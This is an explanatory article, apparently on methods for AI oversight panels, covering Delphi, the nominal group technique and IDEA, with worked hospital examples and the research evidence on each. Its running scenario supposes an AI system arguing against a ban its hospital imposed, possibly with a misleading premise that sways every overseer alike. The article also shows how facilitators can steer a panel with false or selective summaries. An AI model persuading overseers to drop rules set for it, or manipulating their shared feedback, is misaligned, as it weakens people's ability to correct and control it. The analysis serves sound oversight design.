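# Delphi and nominal-group procedures for independent judgment by AI overseers

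## The two methods and the oversight problem

Delphi and the nominal group technique are procedures for reaching a group judgment while keeping members' opinions independent, at least at first. In Delphi, members answer written questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In the nominal group technique, members meet in person, write alone before anyone speaks, and vote privately at the end. Delphi began in American military research, and Sustainability Methods, a wiki on research methods, describes its spread to technological forecasting, management, education, urban planning, drug policy and health care. People who supervise an AI system could use either method.

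Suppose a hospital forbids an AI system to tell patients about abnormal test results before a doctor has read them. The system then argues that the ban is wrong because patients have a right to know what the hospital knows about them, and because some are harmed while their results wait to be read. Five overseers, people who can approve, correct or stop what an AI system does, have the authority to keep or lift the ban. The argument may be sound, or good writing may hide a bad premise, and the overseers have no known correct answer to check it against.

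### Why several judgments, and why separate ones

The hospital's question is a matter of what Norman Dalkey, one of Delphi's inventors, called opinion. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) uses the term for the wide region between knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, and speculation, which has almost none. Part of the hospital's question is factual (how many patients does waiting harm?) and part is moral. Dalkey thought value judgments were vaguer than factual ones and closer to speculation, and the experiments he reported used factual questions, so his findings apply to the moral part only by analogy.

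His case for asking several people starts from arithmetic. Each of the five overseers estimates how many patients a year are harmed by waiting, and the median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. At least half of the answers will be no closer to the true figure than the median is. If the true figure is above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further off than the median, and if it is below, everyone who answered above is. For example, if the answers are 10, 20, 40, 70 and 200 and the true figure is 60, the median, 40, misses by 20, and only the overseer who said 70 did better. The mean's error cannot exceed the average of the individual errors. Here the mean is 68, which misses by 8, while the overseers miss by 52 on average.

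Dalkey also valued group answers for their consistency. Experts with equally good credentials often disagree, so a single expert's answer depends on which expert is asked. In his data, the answers of two randomly drawn groups resembled each other more closely as the groups grew. The hospital also has a simpler reason to consult a group. If one signature can lift the ban, the AI has to persuade only one person.

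Committees normally pool what they know by talking. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) draws on two decades of psychological research to explain why this gives disappointing results. The member who talks most tends to influence the group heavily, but the studies Dalkey relied on found no significant correlation between a member's influence and their competence at the problem. Dewar and Friel's encyclopedia entry *Delphi method* (2001) extends the point to the member with the most authority. Among the hospital's overseers, that may be the chief physician. If the chief physician speaks first, the nurse who noticed the bad premise may decide she must have misread it.

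Dalkey's next complaint was noise, by which he meant irrelevant or redundant talk. Much of what people say in a meeting serves personal or group interests, and it can be hard to spot because it sounds like work on the problem. He also worried about pressure to conform, and cited the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose experiments showed how badly a group can distort an individual's judgment. He added that in experiments at RAND and elsewhere, the group's answer after discussion was more often than not less accurate than the median of individual estimates made without discussion.

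### Where the methods came from

RAND, a research institute that advised the United States Air Force, became an independent non-profit in May 1948. Dewar and Friel trace Delphi to studies of decision making that began there that year. One early in-house project combined the published forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which had the advantage that race results came in within a day.

The Air Force's own questions had no such check. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* retells the most famous one, which was how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer, a mathematician, put the question to seven experts by anonymous questionnaire. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics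 engineer. Their first answers ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, a hundredfold difference. After further rounds, the answers ran from 167 to 360 (the article also gives the upper figure as 367), so the highest was a little over twice the lowest.

The report stayed top secret for ten years. heise online dates it to November 1951, which is hard to reconcile with Dalkey's recollection that he and Helmer introduced repeated rounds with feedback in 1953. The openly published account, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), gives the method's aim as the most reliable consensus of opinion that a group of experts could provide.

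The narrowing alone does not show that the estimates became more accurate, because nobody could look up the right number of bombs and a panel can converge on a wrong figure as easily as on a right one. Dalkey conceded in 1967 that where nobody can confirm the answer, "all we can say is that opinions do converge". He also could not yet tell how much of the convergence came from members learning something, how much from rethinking the problem, and how much from the social pressure that Delphi was supposed to reduce. RAND itself published the harshest criticism of this kind. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies, argued that the method produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and recommended that institutions drop it until someone had established its principles by experiment.

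By then the method had settled into a recognisable form, although Sackman complained, with some justice, that no universally agreed definition existed. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three features, and his paper of the year before explains which fault of discussion each one is meant to reduce:

- Anonymity: members answer privately, usually by questionnaire, and nobody attaches names to the opinions that go back to the group. This weakens the dominant individual.
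- Controlled feedback: between rounds the members receive a summary of the previous round's answers and may revise their own. This cuts down noise, because members no longer speak to each other except through the summary.
- A statistical group answer: the result is a figure such as the median of the last round. Nobody has to agree with anybody, and a spread of opinion at the end is normal, which takes away some of the pressure to conform.

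Making no attempt at unanimity fits poorly with the aim stated in 1963, which was to reach the most reliable consensus. The difference matters for an overseer panel because a lone dissenter may be the only member who has found the flaw.

The nominal group technique came from social planning. According to SSWM, a toolbox for sanitation and water management, Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed it in 1968. They described it in print in 1971. It has four stages. First, each member silently writes down ideas in answer to a question. NDSU (2024), a guide from North Dakota State University, allows four to five minutes for this. Members then take turns reading out one idea at a time until all the ideas are on a flipchart. Next, the group discusses the list for clarification, and whoever suggested an idea explains it and answers questions. Finally, the members vote privately on priorities,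 and those votes decide the outcome.

That last stage comes from *Nominal Group Technique (NGT)*, a teaching handout that follows the textbook Delbecq and Van de Ven wrote with David Gustafson in 1975. NDSU cites the same book but only has the group prioritise its top three or four ideas, so a facilitator who follows that wording could end the session with an open show of hands. For the hospital's overseers, this would undo much of the benefit. According to the handout, the technique balances members' influence and reduces conformity, but members lose their anonymity midway, when everyone learns which ideas are the chief physician's. Silent writing helps the nurse's objection reach the flipchart, but only a private ballot keeps the chief physician from seeing how she votes.

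### What the terms mean

"Nominal group" has two nearly opposite meanings. It can mean the structured meeting of Delbecq and Van de Ven, or a group in name only, whose members never interact and whose answers are averaged or counted. O'Brien (1978) uses the second meaning in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, where he lists "pooled nominal group judgments" among the features of Delphi. A reader who confuses the two could credit structured meetings with results from people who never met. "Statistical group" is a safer name for people who never interact. An interacting group discusses freely and reaches an answer together with no set procedure.

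| Arrangement | What members learn of each other's answers | Where the group's answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting group | Whatever anyone says, and who said it | Open agreement |
| Statistical group | Nothing | An average or count of separate answers |
| Delphi | An anonymous summary between rounds | The median, or a similar figure, of the last round |
| Nominal group technique | The ideas and their owners, but not the votes | A tally of private votes |

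Both methods also need a facilitator, the person or system that writes the questions, collects the answers and prepares the feedback. Feedback is what the members see between rounds, which can be statistics, written reasons or both. Sackman's word "manipulated" refers to the facilitator's role, because the facilitator decides what each member learns about the others.

### Overseers who sway each other, and an AI that sways them all

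Every fault on Dalkey's list arises between members of the group, and so does the fault closest to the hospital's problem. In a passage that Sustainability Methods reproduces, Dalkey and Helmer warned that direct confrontation can leave experts with "a predisposition to be swayed by persuasively stated opinions of others", by which they meant fellow experts. INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, a picture from the RAND archives, shows the remedy applied literally, with each participant in a separate cubicle.

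Putting the overseers in separate cubicles does not protect them from a message that reaches every cubicle. When the AI system argues for lifting the ban, all five overseers receive the argument, whether as one text sent to everyone or as a separate appeal to each. If the argument is misleading, it can mislead them all in the same direction. This is correlated persuasion, in which one source moves several overseers the same way, so that their errors coincide. A panel can therefore remove the chief physician's influence without weakening the AI's.

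Suppose the argument exaggerates the danger of waiting and adds 100 to each of the overseers' earlier estimates. The answers become 110, 120, 140, 170 and 300, against a true figure of 60. The median misses by 80 where it used to miss by 20. The mean, 168, misses by 108, which is also the overseers' average individual error, so averaging does no better than picking one overseer at random. Dalkey's guarantees still hold, but they mean only that the group will do no worse than its typical member, who is now badly wrong. Dalkey thought that in practice the range of answers was very likely to include the truth, which seems a fair expectation when nobody is lobbying the people who answer.

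Agreement among the five does not show whether this has happened, because a sound argument should also persuade all of them. If the ban is a mistake, five votes to lift it are the right result. Dalkey remarked in 1967 that uniform answers are not necessarily solid. This is easy to forget when ballots are separate, because the five votes look like independent confirmations even though they may all rest on the same argument.

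Dalkey raised a related problem. He wrote that a group has at least as much information as any one member, but also at least as much misinformation, which he said people usually overlook when they praise groups. He suggested that part of a group's work should be to actively suppress misinformation, and admitted that nobody could yet determine whether Delphi had any way to do this. He was thinking of errors that panelists bring with them, which differ from person to person and may partly cancel. An AI system's argument, however, can give all five overseers the same error. Separating the overseers protects them from the chief physician's influence, but it also keeps the nurse who spots the bad premise from telling the others, unless the facilitator passes on her objection.

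## Running a panel step by step

Suppose the hospital considers a smaller step than lifting the ban. The AI system would be allowed to tell patients about raised cholesterol before a doctor has read the result, but it would still have to wait for the doctor before reporting any other abnormal result. Two more overseers join the original five, and the hospital asks all seven how likely this permission is to lead to a violation within 90 days. Delphi suits this question because the answer is a number. For a more open question, such as what could go wrong, a nominal group meeting is a better fit.

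Much of the practical advice on Delphi comes from *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, in which Rowe and Wright drew a list of principles from the experimental literature. They warn against treating the principles as certainties, because few experimenters had deliberately varied one feature of Delphi while holding the rest constant, and many had used students and simplified questionnaires.

### Before the first round

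A Delphi question has to mean the same thing to everyone who answers it. If one overseer counts a badly worded cholesterol message as a violation and another counts only disclosing a cancer test result, their estimates will differ even if they expect the same behaviour from the system. The hospital could define a violation as the system telling a patient about any abnormal result other than cholesterol before a doctor has read it.

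Rowe and Wright illustrate how much wording matters with a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% said so when asked whether this extended to letting radicals hold meetings and express their views to the community. The longer question is clearer about what freedom of speech involves, but the word "radicals" invites an emotional answer, as "leak" would in the hospital's questionnaire. Rowe and Wright also advise stating both sides of an outcome, because people choose differently when they read that 60% will survive than when they read that 40% will die. The hospital would therefore ask for both the chance of a violation and the chance of 90 days without one. If the two answers didn't add up to 100%, Rowe and Wright would show the member the discrepancy and let the member resolve it.

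Rowe and Wright prefer frequencies to probabilities where possible. In one experiment they describe, students were overconfident about their individual answers to general knowledge questions but accurate about how many they had got right. The questionnaire could ask in how many of 100 similar hospitals the permission would lead to a violation within 90 days, so that an answer of 10 means 10%. But the 100 hospitals are imaginary, and Rowe and Wright concede that people can only give a subjective probability for a truly unique event.

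*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) warns that people anchor on figures they have just read, even irrelevant ones. It recommends handing out background information after the first answers are in, so that members start from their own reasoning. A trial run of the questions is also worthwhile, because a review can miss ambiguous wording. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 76 people were asked to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them for clarity.

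Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 panel members who know the subject and whose knowledge differs. They cite an experiment by Jolson and Rossow (1971) in which panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields, and less accurate on other questions. People who know the subject can be hard to identify. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise had any important correlation with accuracy. The hospital would do better to recruit for variety than for seniority, for instance by including a laboratory technician and someone who has read the system's logs.

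The evidence on panel size is thin. Rowe and Wright found two direct tests, one with panels of 5 to 11 members and one with panels of 3 to 11, and neither showed a clear difference in accuracy. On the reef questions, the combined answers of all 58 people who finished both rounds were about as good as those of the average group of five to nine. But Dalkey found that the average error kept falling as groups grew to 29, the largest size he had. He drew his groups at random from a large stock of students' answers to almanac questions, and averaging over many draws may reveal a trend that results from a few live panels are too noisy to show. Larger panels also cost more, each extra member adds another set of reasons for the others to read, and few hospitals will have 29 people with authority over the system.

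Members also drop out between rounds. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 left, mostly because they were too busy. Hemming and colleagues advise recruiting 10 to 12 people to be safe. At the reef study's dropout rate, a hospital that needs seven final answers should invite nine or ten.

### The rounds, and when to stop

In the classical Delphi, the first round has no fixed questions. Members write down what they think matters, and the facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire for the following rounds. Most facilitators now skip this open round to save effort, but on an oversight panel that takes away members' chance to object that the hospital is asking the wrong question. The nurse might point out that the permission's main danger is a frightening message arriving at night, which the hospital's definition of a violation would not count.

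In a structured first round, the seven overseers each answer alone and write a reason. Their estimates, from lowest to highest, are 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60%. The median is the fourth estimate, 10%. The quartiles mark off the middle half of the estimates. With seven members, the lower quartile is the middle of the three estimates below the median, 5%, and the upper quartile is the middle of the three above it, 30%.

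The facilitator sends these figures back with the reasons. Under the classical rule, only members outside the quartiles have to give reasons, which here means the overseers who said 2% and 60%. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everyone, since people can reach the same figure for different reasons. One overseer may say 5% because the system has behaved well so far, and another because the hospital's software blocks most other messages. If the software has a fault, only the second estimate becomes unreliable. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes a second questionnaire that also shows each member their own earlier answer. To prepare it, the facilitator has to know who gave which answer, so members are anonymous only to each other.

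In round two the overseers reconsider and answer again.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (%) | 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30, 60 | 4, 5, 8, 10, 12, 20, 40 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
| Quartiles | 5 and 30 | 5 and 20 |
| Mean | 18 | 14 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 13 | 11 |

The gap between the highest and lowest answers shrank from 58 points to 36, and the gap between the quartiles from 25 to 15, but the median stayed at 10%. As with RAND's bomb estimates, the narrowing is no evidence that 10% is right. The mean fell from 18% to 14%, which is an improvement if the true chance is 5%. If the true chance is 40%, the mean moved the wrong way and the median was 30 points too low in both rounds. The outcome after 90 days will not show which figure is right, because a single violation is compatible with either.

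Agreement in round one deserves more weight than agreement in later rounds, at least when nothing has influenced all the members beforehand. In Dalkey's experiments, the average first-round error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so students who independently gave similar answers tended to be closer to the truth. By round two the members have seen the median, and some may have moved towards it. So the facilitator should record the first-round spread and report it with the final result.

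Rowe and Wright would end the rounds once the answers are stable, even if members still disagree. They consider it a mistake to add rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus, because a member with a good reason for an unusual estimate may hold to it indefinitely. They suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough, but the evidence for three is slight. One study they cite found that quality improved up to the fourth round, and another found that accuracy improved up to the third and then declined.

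The median is the same in both rounds, but that isn't enough to show that the seven overseers' answers are stable. If the overseers stayed in the same order from lowest to highest estimate, five of them changed their answers, and the highest estimate fell by 20 points. A third round would show whether that overseer has settled at 40% or would go lower. A workable rule would be to stop once neither quartile moves by more than a few points and hardly anyone changes their answer, with a limit of three or four rounds.

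McMillan and colleagues report that health researchers, by contrast, usually fix the number of rounds in advance, most often at two because people drop out, and that they must also decide beforehand what will count as consensus. Setting the rule in advance prevents the facilitator from choosing one that suits the result. One common rule uses ratings from 1 to 9. A median of 7 or more means that the panel finds a proposal appropriate, unless at least a third of the members rate it at the opposite end of the scale. If the seven overseers rate the permission 1, 2, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, the median is 7 and the two objectors make up less than a third of the panel, so the rule records a consensus in favour. A hospital that uses such a rule should therefore attach the objectors' reasons to the result.

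### Turning seven answers into one

Rowe and Wright would average the members' final answers with equal weights. If a few extreme answers might distort the mean, they suggest using the median or a trimmed mean, which leaves those answers out. For the seven overseers, the median is 10%, the trimmed mean 11% and the ordinary mean 14%. The ordinary mean is higher mainly because one overseer says 40%, while the other six average just under 10%.

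The best choice depends on why she says it. Extreme answers are often mistakes. One participant in the reef study predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, then corrected this to 0.6 after analysing the data, and the eventual count was 0.14. The median protects a panel from such mistakes, but it can also hide the view of a member who has found something the others missed. She could raise her estimate from 40% to 95% and the median would still be 10%. For a decision about safety, the hospital should look at the quartiles and the highest estimate as well as the median, and read the reason for the highest estimate before it acts.

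Unequal weights would make sense if the hospital knew who judged best. According to Rowe and Wright, one group of researchers got better estimates by keeping only the members who did best on an external measure of expertise, but selecting members by how confident they were did not help. Hemming and colleagues report that past performance on similar questions can identify the most valuable experts. Overseers who rule on permissions every month could build such a record, but they would not have one for the first permission, so equal weights are the sensible default there.

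### A nominal group meeting

Dunham's *Nominal Group Technique* (1998) gives a full script for the meeting, based heavily on the 1975 manual by Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson. He recommends the technique for judgments that call for creative solutions, and excludes routine decisions and bargaining. Each meeting should deal with a single topic. The seven overseers would meet to list what could go wrong if the system gets the cholesterol permission and decide which dangers matter most.

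Dunham seats five to nine people at a table arranged in a U, with a flipchart at the open end. Moss, in *The Nominal Group Technique*, allows up to ten, while McMillan and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of seven. Who sits together matters more than it does in a Delphi. McMillan and colleagues say that organisers usually put people of similar status in the same meeting so that rank does not silence anyone, which conflicts with the advice to mix members as much as possible. Dunham's script has the leader announce that there are no status differences in the room, but a nurse may find this hard to believe when the chief physician is present. She would have a better chance of speaking freely if nurses and physicians met separately first and came together later.

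The leader first reads the question aloud and hands it out in writing. Members then spend five minutes silently writing down ideas in short phrases, without looking at each other's sheets. The leader should not suggest answers when clarifying the question. McMillan and colleagues allow up to 20 minutes for this stage and send the question out in advance, which suits oversight better because members may need more than five minutes to notice a subtle flaw in a permission. Dunham also has the leader write down ideas like any other member, which is harmless with an outside leader but unwise if the leader is the chief physician.

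The leader then goes round the table and takes one idea from each person per turn, until nobody has any left. Each idea goes on the flipchart with a number, in the member's own words and without comment. Anyone may pass and rejoin later, and members can add new ideas that occur to them while listening when their next turn comes. Members do not repeat an idea already on the chart, though they may offer a variation. This saves time, but the chart doesn't show whether one person or all seven thought of an idea independently. The hospital can work this out from the members' sheets if the leader collects them afterwards.

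Discussion starts only when the list is complete. The group takes each idea in order, to clear up misunderstandings and hear the reasoning behind it, and the leader keeps the discussion moving so that every idea gets some attention. Anyone may explain an idea, and whoever proposed it need not defend it, so the nurse can let someone else make her case. The group can merge overlapping ideas if everyone agrees, but if the nurse's point that the system confuses two test codes is merged into "technical errors", nobody can vote for that point any more.

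For the vote, each member picks the five most important ideas and writes each on a separate index card. The member gives 5 points to the most important idea, 1 to the least important of the remaining four, 4 to the most important of the remaining three, 2 to the less important of the last two and 3 to the final card. Working inwards from the extremes is easier than ranking all five at once. The leader shuffles the cards, then tallies the numbers as a member reads them out. In a group of seven, colleagues may recognise each other's handwriting, so printed ballots or a voting form would be safer.

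The scoring rule can change the outcome. Under Dunham's points, an idea that one overseer ranks first and the other six leave out scores 5, while an idea that three overseers rank fourth scores 6. Moss describes an alternative that scores each rank by its reciprocal, so first place is worth 1, second place a half and fourth place a quarter. The single first place then scores 1 and the three fourth places total 0.75, which reverses the order. (Moss also divides by the number of members, but this does not affect the comparison.) If the hospital fears missing a serious danger that only one person has seen, reciprocals are the better choice.

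Dunham includes an optional second vote after a short discussion of the leading ideas. The discussion lets members correct misunderstandings, but it can also influence their votes. Burton (1987) reported in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* that even slight negativity could significantly sway the final vote. If the group votes twice, the hospital should keep both results and find out why if they differ.

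### IDEA, a hybrid of the two

Rowe and Wright also use the name nominal group technique for a version in which members estimate privately, talk, and then estimate privately again. The IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, develops this pattern in more detail. Hemming and colleagues trace it to requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. Its developers later refined it in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011.

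In the investigate stage, members clarify what the question means, look for evidence on their own and give a first private estimate. For a probability, they state the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and then their best guess. This order makes them consider evidence for extreme values before they settle on a figure. An overseer whose best guess is 10% might give 1% and 50% as limits. The hospital would then learn how unsure she is, which the seven single percentages in the Delphi could not show.

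For quantities, such as the number of patients harmed by waiting, members answer a fourth question about how confident they are that the true value lies between their two limits. To make the answers comparable, the analyst rescales every interval to the same level of confidence, which was 80% in the reef study. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80 and divides it by the member's stated confidence. Suppose an overseer's best guess is 40 patients, with limits of 25 and 70 and a confidence of 60%. The lower distance grows from 15 to 20 and the upper one from 30 to 40, so the 80% interval runs from 20 to 80. Members see the adjusted limits and can change them in the next round if the limits no longer reflect what they believe.

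The members then discuss the results, which a Delphi does not allow. They see everyone's estimates without names, and the facilitator asks the members with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their thinking. Hemming and colleagues want the discussion to settle what the words mean, share evidence and test the reasoning, not to produce agreement. Each member then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these mathematically. In the reef study the analyst took the mean, which for the seven overseers would give 14% rather than 10%.

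IDEA can also start from an open question, as a nominal group meeting does. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants submitted emerging issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them, and scored them anonymously again. However, Hemming and colleagues restrict IDEA to questions of fact. The hospital could use it to estimate how many patients the ban harms, but it was not designed to decide whether patients have a right to their results.

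### Time, cost and what members can see

The reef study gives a realistic idea of how long an IDEA panel takes by email. After a conference call on 1 March 2016, participants had two weeks to give their first answers. Feedback went out on 18 March, ten days of discussion by email followed, and the second round closed on 4 April. The process took five weeks, not counting the time spent writing questions and recruiting. Hemming and colleagues thought a two-day workshop could replace the email process if money were available.

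| | Delphi | Nominal group technique | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 days or more for two rounds, according to McMillan and colleagues | About two hours for one question | Two to six weeks after preparation, according to Hemming and colleagues |
| Main cost | The facilitator's work between rounds | Getting everyone into one room | Members' time for discussion, or travel to a workshop |
| What members see | A summary and unsigned reasons | Each other, and who offers which idea | Unsigned estimates, and the discussion |
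| What members do not see | Who gave which answer or reason | Who voted for what | Who gave which estimate, unless the discussion gives it away |

Speed could determine which procedure to use for some oversight questions. A month-long Delphi is acceptable for a permission that will stand for years, but useless if the overseers must decide this afternoon whether to stop the system. A nominal group meeting takes only hours, but Dunham warns that it needs long preparation, so it would not suit that decision either.

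According to *Nominal Versus Delphi Techniques*, advocates of the nominal group technique regard face-to-face contact as its main advantage, while advocates of Delphi regard it as its main fault. At the hospital, meeting in person helps if the nurse can speak freely in front of the chief physician, because she can explain the bad premise and answer questions about it immediately. Otherwise, she is better off writing her objection anonymously.

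In a Delphi, however, the other members would not know if the facilitator had shortened the nurse's written objection or left it out, whereas in a nominal group meeting everyone can see that her idea reached the flipchart in her own words. In an IDEA panel, Hemming and colleagues let the person who needs the answer also facilitate, but only if that person has no conflict of interest. This condition would exclude a hospital manager who wants the cholesterol permission approved.

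## Feedback between rounds and who writes it

None of the overseers who changed their estimates in round two crossed the median, so it stayed at 10%. For the median to become more accurate, some overseers have to cross it. Feedback that reports only an average gives them no reason to do that, because they need to learn something new or notice a mistake of their own.

### Learning or conforming

For Delphi to work as its supporters hope, members who know little should change their answers and members who know a lot should keep theirs. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, say more exactly that people with less accurate first answers must move towards people with more accurate ones more than the other way round.

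Suppose the true chance of a violation is 40%, and the estimate of 60% came from the nurse, who has seen the system confuse two test codes. The five overseers with the lowest estimates read her reason and raise their estimates to 15, 20, 20, 25 and 30%. She and the overseer who said 30% keep theirs. The median rises from 10% to 25%, which is much closer to the true chance but still too low.

The rival explanation is that members move towards the majority whether or not the majority knows anything. The nurse sees that four of her six colleagues said 10% or less, decides that she has given one incident too much weight, and drops to 20%. The overseer at 30% drops to 15%. The median is still 10%, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers is 18 points, compared with 45 when the others learned from her. A facilitator who judged the panel by how closely its members agreed would therefore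 prefer this result, even though it is worse.

Both things can happen on the same panel, depending on what its members know. Rowe and Wright give the example of people who have no idea how wide Jupiter is. They can sensibly move towards the group's average, but that average is made up of equally uninformed guesses, so the final answer may be no better than the first.

Anonymity alone does not ensure independent judgment. O'Brien counted 19 studies that compared signed with unsigned questionnaires, and 13 of them found no difference in the answers. Anonymity may still help the nurse, but she can still see that no one else shares her view. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, concluded from social psychology that some pressure towards consensus remains in a Delphi. They also warned that a panelist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise. If the chief physician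 writes "there is no realistic danger" without signing it, the certainty may still impress people.

### Averages against written reasons

The simplest test of feedback compares Delphi groups with control groups whose members answer again without seeing anyone else's answers, as Boje and Murnighan (1982) and Parenté and colleagues (1984) did. Rowe and Wright say these comparisons suggest that feedback is unnecessary or even harmful, but they blame the kind of feedback, since most experimenters supplied only means or medians. This explains the results only partly, because Boje and Murnighan also passed on some written arguments. Rowe and Wright suspect that no feedback format would have worked with that study's participants and task.

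In 1996 they tested the explanation themselves. Participants forecast economic and political events over repeated rounds under three feedback conditions: no feedback, means and medians, or other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most with reasons. People who read reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to be towards the right answer. With averages or no feedback, people made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy.

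Rowe and Wright took this to mean that social pressure changes opinions more readily than information does, but that information improves them. The claim about information follows from the results, but the claim about pressure is weaker, because people who saw no feedback also changed their opinions more than those who read reasons, even though they were under no social pressure. Some of the change in any Delphi probably comes from people simply reconsidering their answers.

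The experiment also tested reasons without averages, whereas Rowe and Wright recommend sending both. They cite Best (1974) for some evidence that reasons and averages together work better than averages alone, but this does not show that averages help anyone who already has the reasons. The hospital could send the reasons first, let the overseers revise their estimates, and only then reveal the median. This would require an extra round, but the overseers' first revisions could not be a response to the median.

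### Majority influence

*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) examines majority influence, expertise and confidence as possible causes of panelists changing their answers. These causes are hard to separate on a real panel. The majority is often right, so a member who joins it may be swayed by its size or by better arguments.

Bolger and colleagues avoided this problem by showing every participant a majority that disagreed with them. They asked 252 people recruited online ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events. Participants gave a reason for each answer and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, taken from an earlier study of 30 people, and could revise their own. Whether a participant had said yes or no, two-thirds of the answers shown contradicted them, so the direction of the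 majority gave no information about which answer was correct.

Confidence before the feedback had no reliable effect on how often people changed their answers. Confident people should have changed less often if members who know more hold their ground and confidence reflects knowledge. People with high scores for actively open-minded thinking, a measure of how receptive they are to evidence, were more likely to change their answers. People changed their answers less often in simulated groups of 10 than in groups of 7, then more often again as the groups grew to 19, but larger groups did not produce more improvement.

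The participants were members of the public answering questions about the news, and confidence may be a better guide to knowledge among people who work with the system every day. The result is still a problem for the hopeful account, which depends on people with accurate estimates keeping them. When the majority is wrong, an open-minded nurse may be the first to give up a correct estimate, even though open-mindedness is a good quality in an overseer.

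*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a multiple-choice experiment in which participants saw only a summary of each other's answers. The questions had definite correct answers, and the experimenters gave participants an incentive to admit ignorance, but they still found substantial social influence.

Bolger and colleagues used simulated panels partly because they needed fewer participants. They calculated that a proper comparison of real Delphi panels of five and nine members would take 840 people, while the simulated version needs 120, plus perhaps 60 more to supply the answers. They created a majority by choosing which existing answers to show and how often to repeat them, which shows how much a facilitator can do without inventing an opinion.

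### When the summary is false

A member who moves towards a genuine median may be making good use of what her colleagues know. An invented median reflects none of their knowledge, so any movement towards it shows the influence of the summary itself. O'Brien cites three studies in which experimenters gave panels invented first-round results: Cyphert and Gant (1970), on teacher education, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), and Francis (1977). The average opinion in the second round moved towards the invented results. Scheibe and his colleagues had participants weigh goals for an imaginary transport project, and altered the feedback to measure how strongly it influenced them.

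O'Brien concluded that Delphi can guide opinion as well as collect it. The members had every reason to believe the figures came from their colleagues, so they were not necessarily being foolish, and someone who ignored a false summary for no particular reason would also ignore an accurate one.

O'Brien's review reports the direction of these shifts but not their size, or whether members moved back once they saw the true figures. A simple calculation shows why they might not have. Suppose each overseer moves halfway from her own estimate to the median the facilitator reports. The true median is 10%, but a dishonest facilitator reports 4%.

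| | Answers (%) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30, 60 | 10 |
| Round two after a true summary | 6, 7.5, 7.5, 10, 12.5, 20, 35 | 10 |
| Round two after a false summary | 3, 4.5, 4.5, 7, 9.5, 17, 32 | 7 |

Every answer in the last row is 3 points lower than it would have been after an accurate summary. If members move a fraction *w* of the way to the reported median, and the facilitator misstates that median by *d* points, each answer shifts by *w* × *d*, which here is 0.5 × (−6) = −3. Averaging the answers cannot remove this shift because it is the same for everyone.

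An honest third round would not remove it either. The facilitator would report the new median of 7%, the overseers would move halfway towards 7%, and the median would stay there. Real people are less mechanical, and the nurse may remember the test codes and return to 60%. O'Brien also mentions two studies in which convergence tended to fade as the time between rounds grew, so part of the effect may be temporary. But a hospital that discovers a false summary can't count on another round to correct its effect.

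A facilitator can also steer a panel by choosing which correct figures to report. After round one, four of the seven overseers put the chance at 10% or less, two put it at 30% or more, and the average is 18%. A facilitator who wants the permission approved would report the first figure, and one who wants it refused would report either of the others.

### Criticism in a nominal group

In a nominal group meeting, members hear each other directly, so whoever speaks in the discussion has some of the influence that a Delphi gives the facilitator. Burton tested the extent of this influence with 28 students proposing ways to improve campus parking. They listed ideas and voted in four small groups, then came together to discuss the ideas and vote again. After the first vote, the facilitator picked two middling ideas, ranked fifth and sixth, and two students secretly working with the facilitator criticised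 them in the discussion. The two ideas came eighth and ninth in the final vote.

Two timekeepers also recorded how long the group spent praising and criticising each idea. On average, an idea gained 3.06 points in the vote for each minute of praise and lost 4.66, about one and a half times as much, for each minute of criticism.

Burton admitted that this was a single run, and he had no matching group in which the two students kept quiet. An earlier group of 41 students ranked the same two ideas third and fifth in its final vote, which suggests that the criticism lowered their ranking, but those were different people. The per-minute figures are weaker evidence, since people may spend longer praising ideas they already intend to vote for. Parking proposals also have no correct ranking, so the experiment shows that two critics can change a private vote, but not that they made it worse.

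Burton suggested dropping the discussion in some cases, for instance when a chief executive is in the room. He also saw a problem with asking the facilitator to limit negative remarks, because the facilitator would then be judging the ideas. An oversight panel has a further reason to allow criticism, since much of its job is finding fault with proposed permissions. Without a discussion, the nurse would also lose her chance to explain how the system confuses test codes. Giving every idea the same fixed time and allowing a reply to each criticism would limit how much two determined critics could damage her idea.

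### An AI as facilitator

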